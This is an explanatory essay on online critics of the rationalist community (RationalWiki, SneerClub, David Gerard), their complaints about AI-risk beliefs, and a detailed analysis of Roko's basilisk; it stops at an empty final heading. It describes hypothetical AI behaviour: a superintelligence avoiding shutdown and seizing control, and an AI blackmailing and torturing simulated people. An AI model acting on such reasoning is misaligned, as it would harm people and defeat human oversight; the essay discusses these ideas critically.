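# SneerClub, RationalWiki and the mockery of rationalist views on AI risk

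## Who mocks the rationalists, and how did it start?

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. The community that grew up around it and related blogs is known as the rationalists, who are unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Many of them believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Since about 2010, a small number of online critics have ridiculed both the community and this belief. The best known are RationalWiki, a volunteer wiki that rebuts and mocks pseudoscience; SneerClub, a forum that began on Reddit; and David Gerard, a writer and system administrator who has been active in both.

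LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in November 2006. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in March 2009 as a separate site for his essays and, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site, presented it as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The essays, known as the Sequences, cover probability, errors of judgment, quantum physics and ethics. In *Rat Traps*, the essayist Sheon Han describes them as the community's foundational texts. Users also discussed subjects well outside the mainstream, such as cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

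The rationalist belief about AI is roughly that engineers may one day build a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every mental task. It would pursue whatever goal its makers gave it, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that this goal includes human welfare. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help with almost any goal, so the machine would have a reason to take control from people, even without malice. If it were clever enough, it would also have the means. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hurry superintelligence along, but began warning about it when he came to think that a carelessly designed one could destroy humanity. He co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the problem.

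### RationalWiki

RationalWiki is older than LessWrong and grew out of an unrelated dispute at Conservapedia, an encyclopedia for American conservatives. In April 2007 Peter Lipson, a doctor of internal medicine, tried to add evidence to Conservapedia's article on breast cancer against its claim that abortion was linked to the disease. Conservapedia's administrators questioned his credentials and shut the discussion down. Lipson and several other contributors gave up on Conservapedia and launched RationalWiki that May. Its stated aims are to rebut pseudoscience and hostility to science, catalogue the ideas of cranks, write about conspiracy theories and about authoritarian and fundamentalist thinking, and examine how the media cover these subjects.

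The resemblance between the names "RationalWiki" and "rationalists" is an accident. A LessWrong user in the thread *What are your thoughts on rational wiki* explained that the wiki's founders chose the word "rational" because they thought it irrational to deny a scientific consensus. The dates are consistent with this, since the wiki opened almost two years before LessWrong.

RationalWiki's editors write from what they call a "snarky point of view", whereas Wikipedia asks its contributors for a neutral one. They mix straight exposition with jokes. In a March 2021 copy of the wiki, the article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* opens with a sober account of his work, his institute and his interest in the singularity (a hypothetical point of runaway technological progress). The photograph beside it is captioned "Yudkowsky's meat suit, 2006 (prior to uploading his consciousness into a quantum computer)". The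 article *LessWrong* there also begins with a description of the forum that few of its users would dispute.

The wiki's first article on LessWrong was milder than its later reputation would suggest. Gerard built the article soon after the forum opened and listed both good and bad points. He found most of the essays very interesting and Yudkowsky's own work thought-provoking, but counted "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky" among the bad points.

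These details come from *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains's long and hostile profile of Gerard. TracingWoodgrains admits to being a close onlooker with strong opinions, and the profile's extensive speculation about Gerard's reasons deserves little weight. But it also quotes Gerard's public comments at length and with dates, so it is a good source for the order of events.

### Gerard on LessWrong, 2010 to 2014

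Gerard, an Australian who later moved to Britain, was arguing on the internet long before LessWrong existed. In the 1990s he ran a website against Scientology, and in 2004 he became a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia. He joined RationalWiki a year after its founding and made more than 30,000 edits there. He also became its system administrator and ran its Twitter account.

In October 2010, a friend who was already a keen participant prodded Gerard into commenting on LessWrong itself. "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me," he wrote in his introduction. "Or productive, anyway." He posted more than three thousand comments over the next few years, and even TracingWoodgrains grants that they were mostly earnest and civil. In an early one, Gerard said he had expected the site to be much weirder than it was. By 2011 he was listing the ways it had benefited him, and he often praised other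 users' intelligence.

For a while Gerard acted as a go-between. He told RationalWiki's readers that LessWrong was "the teetotalling and disapproving older brother of RationalWiki". He suggested to LessWrong's users that they raise the general level of sanity while RationalWiki cleaned up the toxic spills, and he assured them that the teasing was affectionate. Yudkowsky gave him detailed and constructive criticism of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, adding that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen". He also told others that Gerard, though often critical, was not a troll.

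Other LessWrong users had a less favorable view of RationalWiki. Vladimir_M complained that its writers assumed the mainstream academic position was correct on every subject and treated anyone who seriously dissented as a crackpot or an extremist, though he granted that this worked well enough for physics. TracingWoodgrains calls Vladimir_M's view the consensus on LessWrong, which seems too strong. In the thread *RationalWiki's take on LW*, a user named Bugmaster wrote that they had browsed some of the wiki's articles and had not found them unduly biased, "unless snark counts as bias", and asked for examples.

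The friendliness wore off between 2013 and 2014. Gerard had complained from early on about jargon, what he saw as an unexamined libertarian slant, and the occasional poster who wanted to discuss race and IQ. From early 2013 he kept returning to RationalWiki's article on Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. In July or August of that year he was commiserating with another user about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the forum. Early in 2014 he began working heavily on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin, some of whose adherents had turned up on LessWrong. Around the same time he wrote that he found "quite a lot of LW utterly offputting and repellent", and he stopped being a regular that year.

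By then he had a second target, Bitcoin. In May 2011 he had linked on LessWrong to an article critical of it, with some ambivalence. In June he wrote a scathing article himself and started a mocking RationalWiki page. He later wrote two books, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, on Bitcoin, and *Libra Shrugged*, on Facebook's failed attempt at a currency. Outside rationalist circles he is probably better known for these than for his writing about LessWrong.

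Gerard's next target was the AI industry. When the podcaster Stilgherrian interviewed him in October 2024, he was co-editor of the newsletter *Pivot to AI*, and the episode had a title to the effect that AI just doesn't work. That puts Gerard at odds with both AI companies, which sell the technology as powerful, and rationalists, who fear that it will become so.

### SneerClub

SneerClub began separately, among a group of Reddit forums where people, many of them with academic training, laugh at bad scholarship. One of these is r/badphilosophy. By the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky and LessWrong were coming up so often in several of these forums that regulars created r/SneerClub to hold the posts, some of which didn't fit neatly under any one discipline. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* gives 2016 as the starting date, but a slogan in the same entry, "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015",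 suggests it started a year earlier.

SneerClub evidently took its name from a comment by Yudkowsky, which the forum's moderators put in their sidebar. He described the Sneer Club as a standard phenomenon of the internet, made up of "people who enjoy getting together and picking on designated targets", and suggested that such clubs attract bullies. He also guessed that RationalWiki had started as a Sneer Club aimed at homeopathy, whose members then decided they were funny enough to write about everything else. RationalWiki's first target was actually Conservapedia.

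Newcomers have repeatedly asked what the forum is for, and the regulars' answers differ somewhat. One said it exists to follow and mock the bad philosophy, science and politics of self-described rationalists. Another called it a place to vent. A third told a newcomer that "we are jocks who beat up nerds", and someone else then had to explain that this was a joke and that most of the members were nerds too. Some members wrote that they shared the rationalists' stated aims and wanted to understand where the project had gone wrong, so as not to repeat the mistakes. A fair number had been readers of Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who was among LessWrong's most popular writers, and had left because of its politics, especially its treatment of race. Some were specialists annoyed at seeing amateurs handle their subject.

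Being unhelpful is part of the style. When the same newcomer proposed a plain description for the sidebar, a member replied that this would be no fun. Regulars can also be frank about the forum. In one thread, a member observed that any forum devoted to making fun of a group, however much the group deserves it, will attract a disproportionate number of people who are hostile by disposition. Yudkowsky had said something similar about them, but he had also speculated about their psychology.

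The forum also operates on awful.systems, an independent site where members keep a readable archive of the old Reddit threads. The site opened in mid-2023, while moderators across Reddit were closing their forums to protest the company's new charges for outside software that used its data. The Reddit forum survived, and in early 2026 posters at awful.systems were still copying over items from what they called "reddit sneerclub". In one case, Gerard reposted something because Reddit had refused a link to Yarvin's newsletter.

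### How the critics overlap

The mockery can look like a single campaign because the same names and links keep turning up. Gerard posts to SneerClub and maintains RationalWiki's servers. SneerClub's regulars send puzzled newcomers to RationalWiki's articles on LessWrong and effective altruism (a movement, close to the rationalists, that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort). The two sites also mock largely the same things. LessWrong Wiki's *Criticisms of the rationalist movement* has an entry on how skeptics at RationalWiki scorn cryonics and the idea of an AI takeover, which SneerClub also mocks regularly.

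SneerClub and RationalWiki are separate projects. RationalWiki belongs to a nonprofit, the RationalMedia Foundation. Trent Toulouse, who had been hosting the wiki from his home, set up the foundation in 2010 under an earlier name. The wiki has thousands of articles, most of them about things like alternative medicine and creationism, and its editors write for strangers looking up a question online. SneerClub's members write for one another, in threads full of nicknames and old jokes, and don't have to agree on a shared text. One member made a similar distinction between "RationalWiki types", who had always been skeptical of Yudkowsky, and the disappointed former readers of Slate Star Codex who were then arriving. *Pivot to AI* is a third kind of project, a publication about the AI industry.

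The politics of RationalWiki and SneerClub overlap only loosely. RationalWiki's editors write from a progressive position. A Marxist member of SneerClub said it has more Marxists than most forums, but that they are well short of a majority. The rationalists are less libertarian than their reputation suggests. Han cites a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's current blog, the closest thing the community has to a census. About 20% of respondents called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic.

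### Where they stand in late 2026

In April 2025 several people with RationalWiki articles about them sued the wiki's foundation for defamation. For a while there was concern that the foundation might dissolve, but it settled out of court within the month and agreed to delete the articles about the plaintiffs. The wiki is still running. In March 2026 it had more than 8,000 articles and 314 active users, meaning users who had made at least one edit or other logged action in a month.

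Rationalists disagree about whether RationalWiki still matters. In a LessWrong discussion of the lawsuit, one user complained, without giving figures, that people had dismissed the danger from AI because RationalWiki was the first thing Google showed them. Another, who also gave no figures, replied that the wiki's influence had already been falling steeply and that readers had taken it at face value only briefly.

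SneerClub is small but busy. Its sister forum at awful.systems, TechTakes, runs a weekly thread for remarks too slight for their own post. *Stubsack* (2026), the thread for the week ending 1 February, drew 209 posts from 47 people. In SneerClub itself, most posts that winter and spring scored between 9 and 38 votes, though occasionally one passed a hundred. Some posts go beyond sneering. CinnasVerses, a frequent poster, has gone through court filings and tax returns to work out who holds the debt on Lighthaven, the conference venue in Berkeley that LessWrong's operators run.

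Gerard was posting there too in the spring of 2026. That February he had returned to Stilgherrian's podcast, still waiting for the AI bubble to burst.

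## What do the critics say is wrong, and is the ridicule fair?

Most of the jokes rest on one of five complaints. Some of these complaints are about AI and others are about the people who worry about it, so a critic can be right about one subject and wrong about the other.

### Outsiders predicting superintelligence

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, RationalWiki's editors write that he has no formal training in AI and has published almost nothing outside his own institute and blogs. As of 2015, they found two citations of his papers in the journal archive JSTOR, neither related to AI. They also thought he was wrong about how advanced AI would work. He expected it to run on decision theory or Bayesian logic, formal rules for choosing actions and updating beliefs that require impossibly large calculations, while working researchers were trying to reproduce natural intelligence through learning. The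 editors called progress "glacial". Yudkowsky had said that if the Go program AlphaGo beat a top human player, the win would bring the singularity closer. When it won in 2016, the editors answered that computers had already beaten people at checkers and chess and were still well below the level of a human infant.

Two objections from people with a background in AI are stronger. Robin Hanson, who once worked in the field, accepts that machines may eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task, but he doubts that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from feeble to able to take over the world within weeks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig base their objection, in a standard textbook, on the mathematics of computation. According to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, they argue that a machine might be unable to make itself rapidly smarter if there are strong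 limits on how efficiently any algorithm can solve certain problems.

The editors were right about learning. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from enormous quantities of data, and nobody builds them out of decision theory. But progress is no longer glacial, and the complaint about outsiders is weaker because some prominent insiders now share the worry, so credentials no longer separate the two sides. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history of the rationalists, opens with Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, agreed and put the odds above one in ten within ten years. Insiders can be wrong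 too, and Duncan points out that people from the rationalist community staff the labs, so this is less independent confirmation than it looks.

### What Gerard says AI can't do

Gerard's claims are easier to check, because many of them are about what AI can do now. The directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* lists a June 2025 episode called "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think". According to its tagline, these AIs fail at anything outside their training, and the episode's main source is a paper by Apple researchers. Another episode that month, "AI agents don't work", mocked Salesforce for charging more for them. In November 2025 Gerard posted articles dismissing AI benchmarks as marketing and mocking Anthropic's warning about Chinese hackers who used AI. The doubts continued into February 2026, when Stilgherrian told AI's promoters in *The 9pm S-Bend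 of Technology with David Gerard*, "we do not believe your claims".

Some of this was reasonable in mid-2025. That July, METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made the programmers 19% slower, though they thought they had worked faster. METR did not claim that the result would hold for later models, and later models soon did better, as the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) recounts.

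The evidence of 2026 goes against Gerard's general claim. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A model that could only repeat its training could not have done that, and the proof is hard to call marketing because a computer has checked it. METR reported in November that public models succeeded about half the time on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The evidence on hacking supports the skeptics more. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents that autumn, but said these were faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks.

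Gerard's criticism is stronger when he writes about particular products and companies. *Pivot to AI* covered Deloitte Australia's refund to the government for a report written with ChatGPT, and a grading system in Massachusetts that mishandled hundreds of school essays. Those failures matter even if other models work well. His prediction of a financial crash also doesn't depend on AI being useless, because investors can overpay for something that works, though the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy billed an interview with him as an explanation of how the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam.

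Better AI removes one reason for dismissing the rationalists, but it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, and informed people still disagree about that. Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Haimes's guest in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes an academic case against runaway machine intelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text that a critic could answer. They have a stake in the matter, because they founded an AI company, Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence. The reply has some merit, since nobody can test extinction in advance,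 but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

The second complaint is that the rationalists can justify anything by multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of lives. RationalWiki's *LessWrong* takes this complaint from a 2012 assessment of Yudkowsky's institute by the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell also found that the institute did not engage with mainstream research and avoided testing its claims, and concluded that a donation would work against the institute's own goals.

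Philosophers call the underlying problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

Critics like to quote an old claim that each dollar given to the institute would save eight lives. A simple illustration shows how someone could arrive at a number like that. Suppose that a dollar lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the expected saving is

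8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives.

Nobody can measure a change of one in a billion. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, counting eight trillion future people would still give an answer of eight.

Most rationalists would reply that they don't think the chance is tiny. If it is one in ten, as Hubinger estimates, the danger to the eight billion people now alive is reason enough to worry. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the GiveWell assessment, later retreated from it, as the wiki's editors acknowledge. The editors are also unfair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* they reduce to "you can't prove this won't happen, therefore you should worry about it". Bostrom makes a positive case for worry, based on the rationalists' argument about machines seeking resources and control.

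The reply doesn't justify the figure of eight lives, though. A high risk makes the problem important, but the value of a donation depends on how much it changes the risk, and that is still a guess.

### A prophet and an apocalypse

Critics probably compare the rationalists to a religion more than to anything else. RationalWiki's editors report the accusation that LessWrong was a personality cult around Yudkowsky, though by 2021 they thought that this appearance had faded and only the like-mindedness remained. Some search engines had begun to suggest "cult" to people who looked up the site, and users started writing "phyg" instead, which is "cult" in a simple letter-swapping cipher.

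Duncan has better material. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, the community's main annual ceremony. The programme included readings and a choir of 28, and the chandeliers went dark one by one as it moved towards the future. At the darkest point the organiser told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

People who believe the world may end will naturally want company, whether or not they are right. Their likeness to a church is a reason to ask whether they hold the belief because of evidence or loyalty. RationalWiki's own article helps the defence here. Its editors write that LessWrong's users do sometimes change their minds when they meet a good argument, which the editors consider rarer than one might think. They also report that the most popular post in the site's history was GiveWell's critical assessment. *On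 Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post that draws on old papers, posts and mailing lists, reports that Yudkowsky's track record was worse than its writer expected. Religious leaders rarely get such criticism from their own side, but the need for a post about deference suggests that readers had been deferring to him.

### Doom as advertising

The fourth complaint is that talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful and draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) finds it strange that the companies say their products could kill everyone while asking for a larger role in regulating them. Greenwood writes that Americans are more worried about jobs, data centres, scams and violence that chatbots have encouraged. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026), academics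 who host a podcast mocking AI hype, treat Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI as part of a "descent into doomerism".

Some of the best evidence for this complaint comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Gyges (2026), in the *Very Sane AI Newsletter*, reproduces a 2023 post in which Altman credits Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested, helped the AI company DeepMind find money and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This account implies that warnings about AI helped to create the companies that now build it, and it is hard to reconcile with RationalWiki's verdict that Yudkowsky had "pretty much no accomplishments of any sort".

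The warnings' value as advertising was a side effect, and the people who gave them mostly weren't selling anything. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a total halt to AI development, which no company would use to sell its products. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic by resigning two months before they vested. The advertising theory fits some executives better than it fits Yudkowsky or Coxon.

It is harder to judge whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Money and legislators' time are limited, so Greenwood has a point about priorities. But some measures, such as outside testing of new models, would address worries about both scams and extinction.

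### Racism and the far right

RationalWiki's editors blame LessWrong's habit of avoiding politics for leaving the site open to neoreactionaries. They say the site treated Silicon Valley libertarianism as politically neutral, and that neoreactionaries took its "cringe-inducing discussions of the merits of racism" as a sign that they were welcome.

The most detailed testimony concerns a neighbouring forum, the Reddit board for Scott Alexander's blog. Its "Culture War" thread, for subjects like race, gender and immigration, drew thousands of comments a week. In February 2019 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom SneerClub often mocked, discussed it in *De-sneering my life*. An anonymous reader replied that they had argued against racists in the thread for more than two years and had lost. The reader, who supplied links, said that users upvoted arguments for white nationalism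 and downvoted rebuttals, and that the other liberals drifted away.

Aaronson had spent some hours in the thread and found appalling comments, but as often as not someone had calmly argued back. He thought places where this happened were rare enough to be worth keeping. Another reader cited a survey in which the forum's members leaned left. The anonymous reader answered that a survey counts everyone once, while a few prolific people write much of what everyone reads. Both accounts could be accurate, and in a survey of the blog's comment section, right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among the frequent commenters. Alexander had already asked the moderators to close the thread, and it moved to its own forum.

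The general reply is that the rationalists and the neoreactionaries were distinct groups that did not much like each other. TracingWoodgrains makes this argument, though a commenter on the EA Forum thought it understated the connection. The charge of tolerance seems well supported for the Culture War thread and weaker for the community as a whole. It has no bearing on whether rationalists are right about AI.

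### Mockery as a method

SneerClub's members don't usually claim to be refuting anyone. When stingpie (2025) complained there that AI safety researchers "can be so dense sometimes", the notice beside the thread read "This is sneer club, not debate club", with an exception for amusing debate. The notice also includes a rule against debating "race scientists", whom the moderators ban. The anonymous reader spent two years in the Culture War thread and started reading SneerClub for relief. That experience is a practical argument for the rule, because calm debate mostly rewards stamina when one side has more people and unlimited time.

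The argument that it's all a joke is less convincing, because people who want to be a source should be judged as one. In the thread *it's out! Embrace The Void podcast, with our esteemed Poptart*, a member said that SneerClub "is not, and never has been, a serious place". The podcast's guest, a regular, more or less agreed but added that "a shocking amount of dirt on these people" turns up there. RationalWiki's editors likewise say that they aren't writing an encyclopedia, but they also list the news outlets that have cited them.

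Yudkowsky told Gerard that "the right to mock has to be earned", which suggests a sensible test of whether the mocker understands the target. RationalWiki sometimes passes. Its editors praise Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem and report Hanson's side of the argument at length. SneerClub rarely tries, which was Aaronson's main objection in an earlier post, *Not the critic who counts*. He had expected that someone there would eventually grant that Yudkowsky was a fool and then ask, just for fun, whether minds far beyond ours are possible, and if not, what rules them out. "That never happens," he wrote. He compared the forum to a blog that attacked the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The blog's author was angry about the state of mathematics but hardly ever explained any mathematics.

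A commenter named Eli Schiff replied that criticism needn't be constructive or useful to its target, that satire has always involved mockery, and that Aaronson's post was itself a sneer. Schiff is right that a joke doesn't need to offer a theory of intelligence, but that also means it isn't evidence against one. In a more personal post in 2019, Aaronson wrote that he had been spending hours every week reading SneerClub and lying awake over it, and had now stopped. He thought he had been looking for proof that people hated nerds like him. This shows that the jokes could hurt the people they targeted, though it doesn't settle who was right.

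Yudkowsky thinks the critics are motivated by status. In the comment that gave SneerClub its name, reproduced on the LessWrong Wiki, he describes a forum of *Harry Potter* fans who regarded themselves as an elite. He says they turned on his own *Harry Potter* story because an outsider's acclaim threatened their standing. He thinks RationalWiki attacked LessWrong for much the same reason, out of resentment towards "skeptics who talk about probability theory like that makes them snooty".

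Even if he is right about their feelings, they could still be right about AI, since an envious person can spot a real mistake. A critic could just as easily use the same method against rationalists and say that they fear AI because it makes them feel important. Judging a belief by where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and Yudkowsky's explanation of it is one of the LessWrong essays that RationalWiki's editors recommend.

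Vladimir_M's old objection, that RationalWiki defers to respectable opinion, is more useful. Another LessWrong user wrote in *What are your thoughts on rational wiki* that "Rationality is their flag, not their method", and complained that its articles contained no new ideas. In *RationalWiki's take on LW*, a user called Multiheaded guessed at a related grievance, that the wiki attacks the follies of the right but not those of the left. Deferring to experts works very well against homeopathy but less well on a forecast, because the experts may change their minds. In 2021 the editors could still cite GiveWell's finding that active researchers did not endorse the institute's ideas about AI, but five years later some of the researchers did.

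### The essays of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, after Coxon's resignation had brought AI risk to a much larger audience, several writers wrote in a similar tone. They cared less about whether superintelligence is possible than about who should make policy on it.

Greenwood, who writes about drones, imagines that the United States had left drone safety to young bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones at people. In this scenario, the aviation experts who worry about drones hitting passenger jets are out of work, and the bloggers live and socialise with employees of the companies they are supposed to check. Gyges argues that AI safety could one day become a proper field of science or policy but has not yet separated itself from Yudkowsky's circle, whose members "shouldn't make policy". Duncan argues more mildly that the public should know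 something about this small subculture before trusting it, since its members work at the labs, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them.

The criticism about independence is fair even if the rationalists are right about the danger, because regulators should not be close friends of the people they regulate. Greenwood's comparison with dogs is weaker. Everyone knows that dogs won't grow thumbs, but people disagree about whether AI could escape human control, so the comparison assumes its conclusion. It also implies that the people who worry about AI are outsiders to the technology, when Coxon and Hubinger helped build it.

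Better-known writers also argued about tone. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused Pinker of personal attacks on people who worry about AI and called his writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker had already denied making such attacks and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous.

Nothing documents SneerClub's influence on any of this, and a shared tone is poor evidence of it. When Greenwood mentions the basilisk, the link goes to Wikipedia rather than SneerClub. The rationalists give satirists plenty to work with, so several people could have come up with the same jokes independently.

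## Does Roko's basilisk show what LessWrong believed?

Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's basilisk, but many accepted ideas it draws on. Yudkowsky also reacted to it so strongly that outsiders could reasonably think he was afraid of it. It is the critics' favourite example, and they often treat it as proof that LessWrong's users believed something absurd about AI.

### How the argument works

Roko was a prolific and well-respected LessWrong user and an intern at Yudkowsky's institute when he published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on 23 July 2010. The dense post combined several ideas already popular on the forum.

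The AI in the argument is benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Such an AI might be able to prevent most deaths. More than 150,000 people die every day, so each day's delay in building it could lead to that many deaths. If it considered only total harms and benefits, it might be willing to hurt a few people to make others build it sooner.

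The obvious difficulty is that the AI doesn't exist yet and can't threaten anyone. Roko got around this with ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions. A standard puzzle there is Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor offers you a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed one. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the clear one behind. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. People who take only the closed box get, on average,

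0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and people who take both get

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

Followers of causal decision theory, the most popular theory among academics, still take both boxes, because the money is either already there or not, and their choice can't change that. Yudkowsky disagreed. In his timeless decision theory, you choose as if you were also deciding what the predictor's model of you does, since you and the model go through the same reasoning.

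In Roko's argument, the predictor is a person alive today and the AI is the one making the choice. Someone who understood the AI well enough would know whether it was going to punish people who had failed to help create it. If it was, they would have a reason to help now. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't punish anyone, because nothing it did could change the past. One that followed timeless decision theory might, if people had helped because it was the kind of AI that would. A threat like this, between parties who can't communicate, is called acausal blackmail.

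Many of the people the AI would punish might be dead by then, so it would simulate their minds and torture the copies. This threatens you only if you think a perfect copy of you is you, as Yudkowsky does. The threat also works only on people who have thought about it, so reading the argument was supposed to put you in danger. Another user compared the argument to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which images called basilisks kill the people who see them.

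Roko did not conclude that readers should obey. When a commenter objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, he replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to plan a different AI that couldn't threaten people working to reduce the risk. He suggested that frightened donors buy a lottery ticket and promise the winnings to AI research. He reasoned that, on the "many worlds" reading of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

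### Where it fails

People can defeat the threat by ignoring it. Suppose the AI gains B from each person who gives in, spends c on punishing each person who doesn't, and a fraction p of people give in. For each person threatened, the policy is worth

pB − (1 − p)c.

If nobody gives in, p is zero and the AI loses c every time. An AI that could predict this would have no reason to make the threat. Yudkowsky gave this answer in his first reply to Roko, saying that people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that he couldn't yet prove it formally, and his decision theory was also unfinished. The blogger Siggy points out in *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper never constructs the theory.

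In the formula, p isn't zero if some people are frightened enough to help the AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post, argues along these lines and notes that many people remain disturbed even after hearing the refutations. But the AI could do better still by accepting the help and skipping the torture, since by the time it exists the help has already been given or withheld. To be sure that it wouldn't do this, even a frightened person would need extremely detailed knowledge of how it worked. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even on purpose.

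The argument also shares a flaw with Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as Christians even if they doubt that God exists, because they would give up only something finite, while the possible reward or punishment is infinite. The usual reply is that there could be other gods, including one who punishes people for believing only to get a reward. Likewise, one can imagine an AI that punishes the people who helped to build it. Yudkowsky said in the original discussion that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to imagine, and by 2020 Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal.

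The threat is easily reversed. Roko's AI was friendly and would have punished people for not trying hard enough to save the world. The blogger Ziz LaSota, whom the *New York Times* quoted in 2025, came to fear eternal torture by a coalition of unfriendly AIs for continuing to try. The defender of the basilisk replies that it is less arbitrary than Pascal's God, because people on this planet would build it. That narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't establish whether the AI would punish those who helped or those who didn't.

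RationalWiki's editors make a further point in *Roko's basilisk*, their article on the subject. They list a dozen conditions that the argument needs, such as that a person can model a superintelligence, that the AI can reconstruct that person, and that it has no better use for its resources. Every condition that has to hold lowers the probability. If there were ten independent ones, each with an even chance, the probability that all of them held would be

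(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024,

or about 1 in 1,000. With a one-in-ten chance each, it would be one in ten billion. The real conditions aren't independent, so this is only an illustration. Roko himself once put the chance of harm at about 1 in 500. Nor will a small probability reassure someone who multiplies it by billions of years of torture. The possibility of opposite AIs is a better answer for that person, because it removes the reason to think that helping is safer than not helping.

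A commenter named Owlmirror also pointed out a contradiction in the argument, under Siggy's post. If the AI can accurately reconstruct the dead, it can bring back everyone who died before it was built, and the deaths that were supposed to make delay so harmful aren't final. If it can't, it can't reconstruct you to punish you. A defender could reply that people would still suffer from war and hunger in the meantime, but that is a much weaker reason for torture.

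### The deletion and the ban

Roko had mentioned in his post that someone at the institute was already having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capital letters, he told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only thinking about them that way could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this would know enough to do it. Within hours he had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if the ideas were false, as he hoped.

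Roko deleted all his other posts and comments and left. When he came back briefly some months later, he said he wished he had never learned any of these ideas. The ban lasted until October 2015, and for years moderators removed discussions that mentioned the basilisk. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers after every deletion, hoping to very slightly raise the chance of harmful regulation and therefore of a catastrophe, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

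Yudkowsky explained himself on Reddit in 2014. He said he had never believed that a benevolent AI would torture people for failing to help. He was shocked that someone who thought they had found an idea that could get its readers tortured would immediately publish it. He regarded the idea as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can do harm merely by being known. He wrote that Roko's version was obviously wrong but that somebody might repair it, and he saw no reason to leave the post up since nobody could benefit from reading it. He admitted that he had been foolish to yell and to delete the post, and elsewhere he called the deletion "a huge mistake".

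His words in 2010 fit most of this explanation, since he was already telling people to ignore blackmail and doubting that anyone knew enough to be at risk. But he also wrote at the time that Roko might have given superintelligences more of a motive "to do extremely evil things", so readers then could hardly have known that he thought the original version was obviously wrong.

### What the critics claimed

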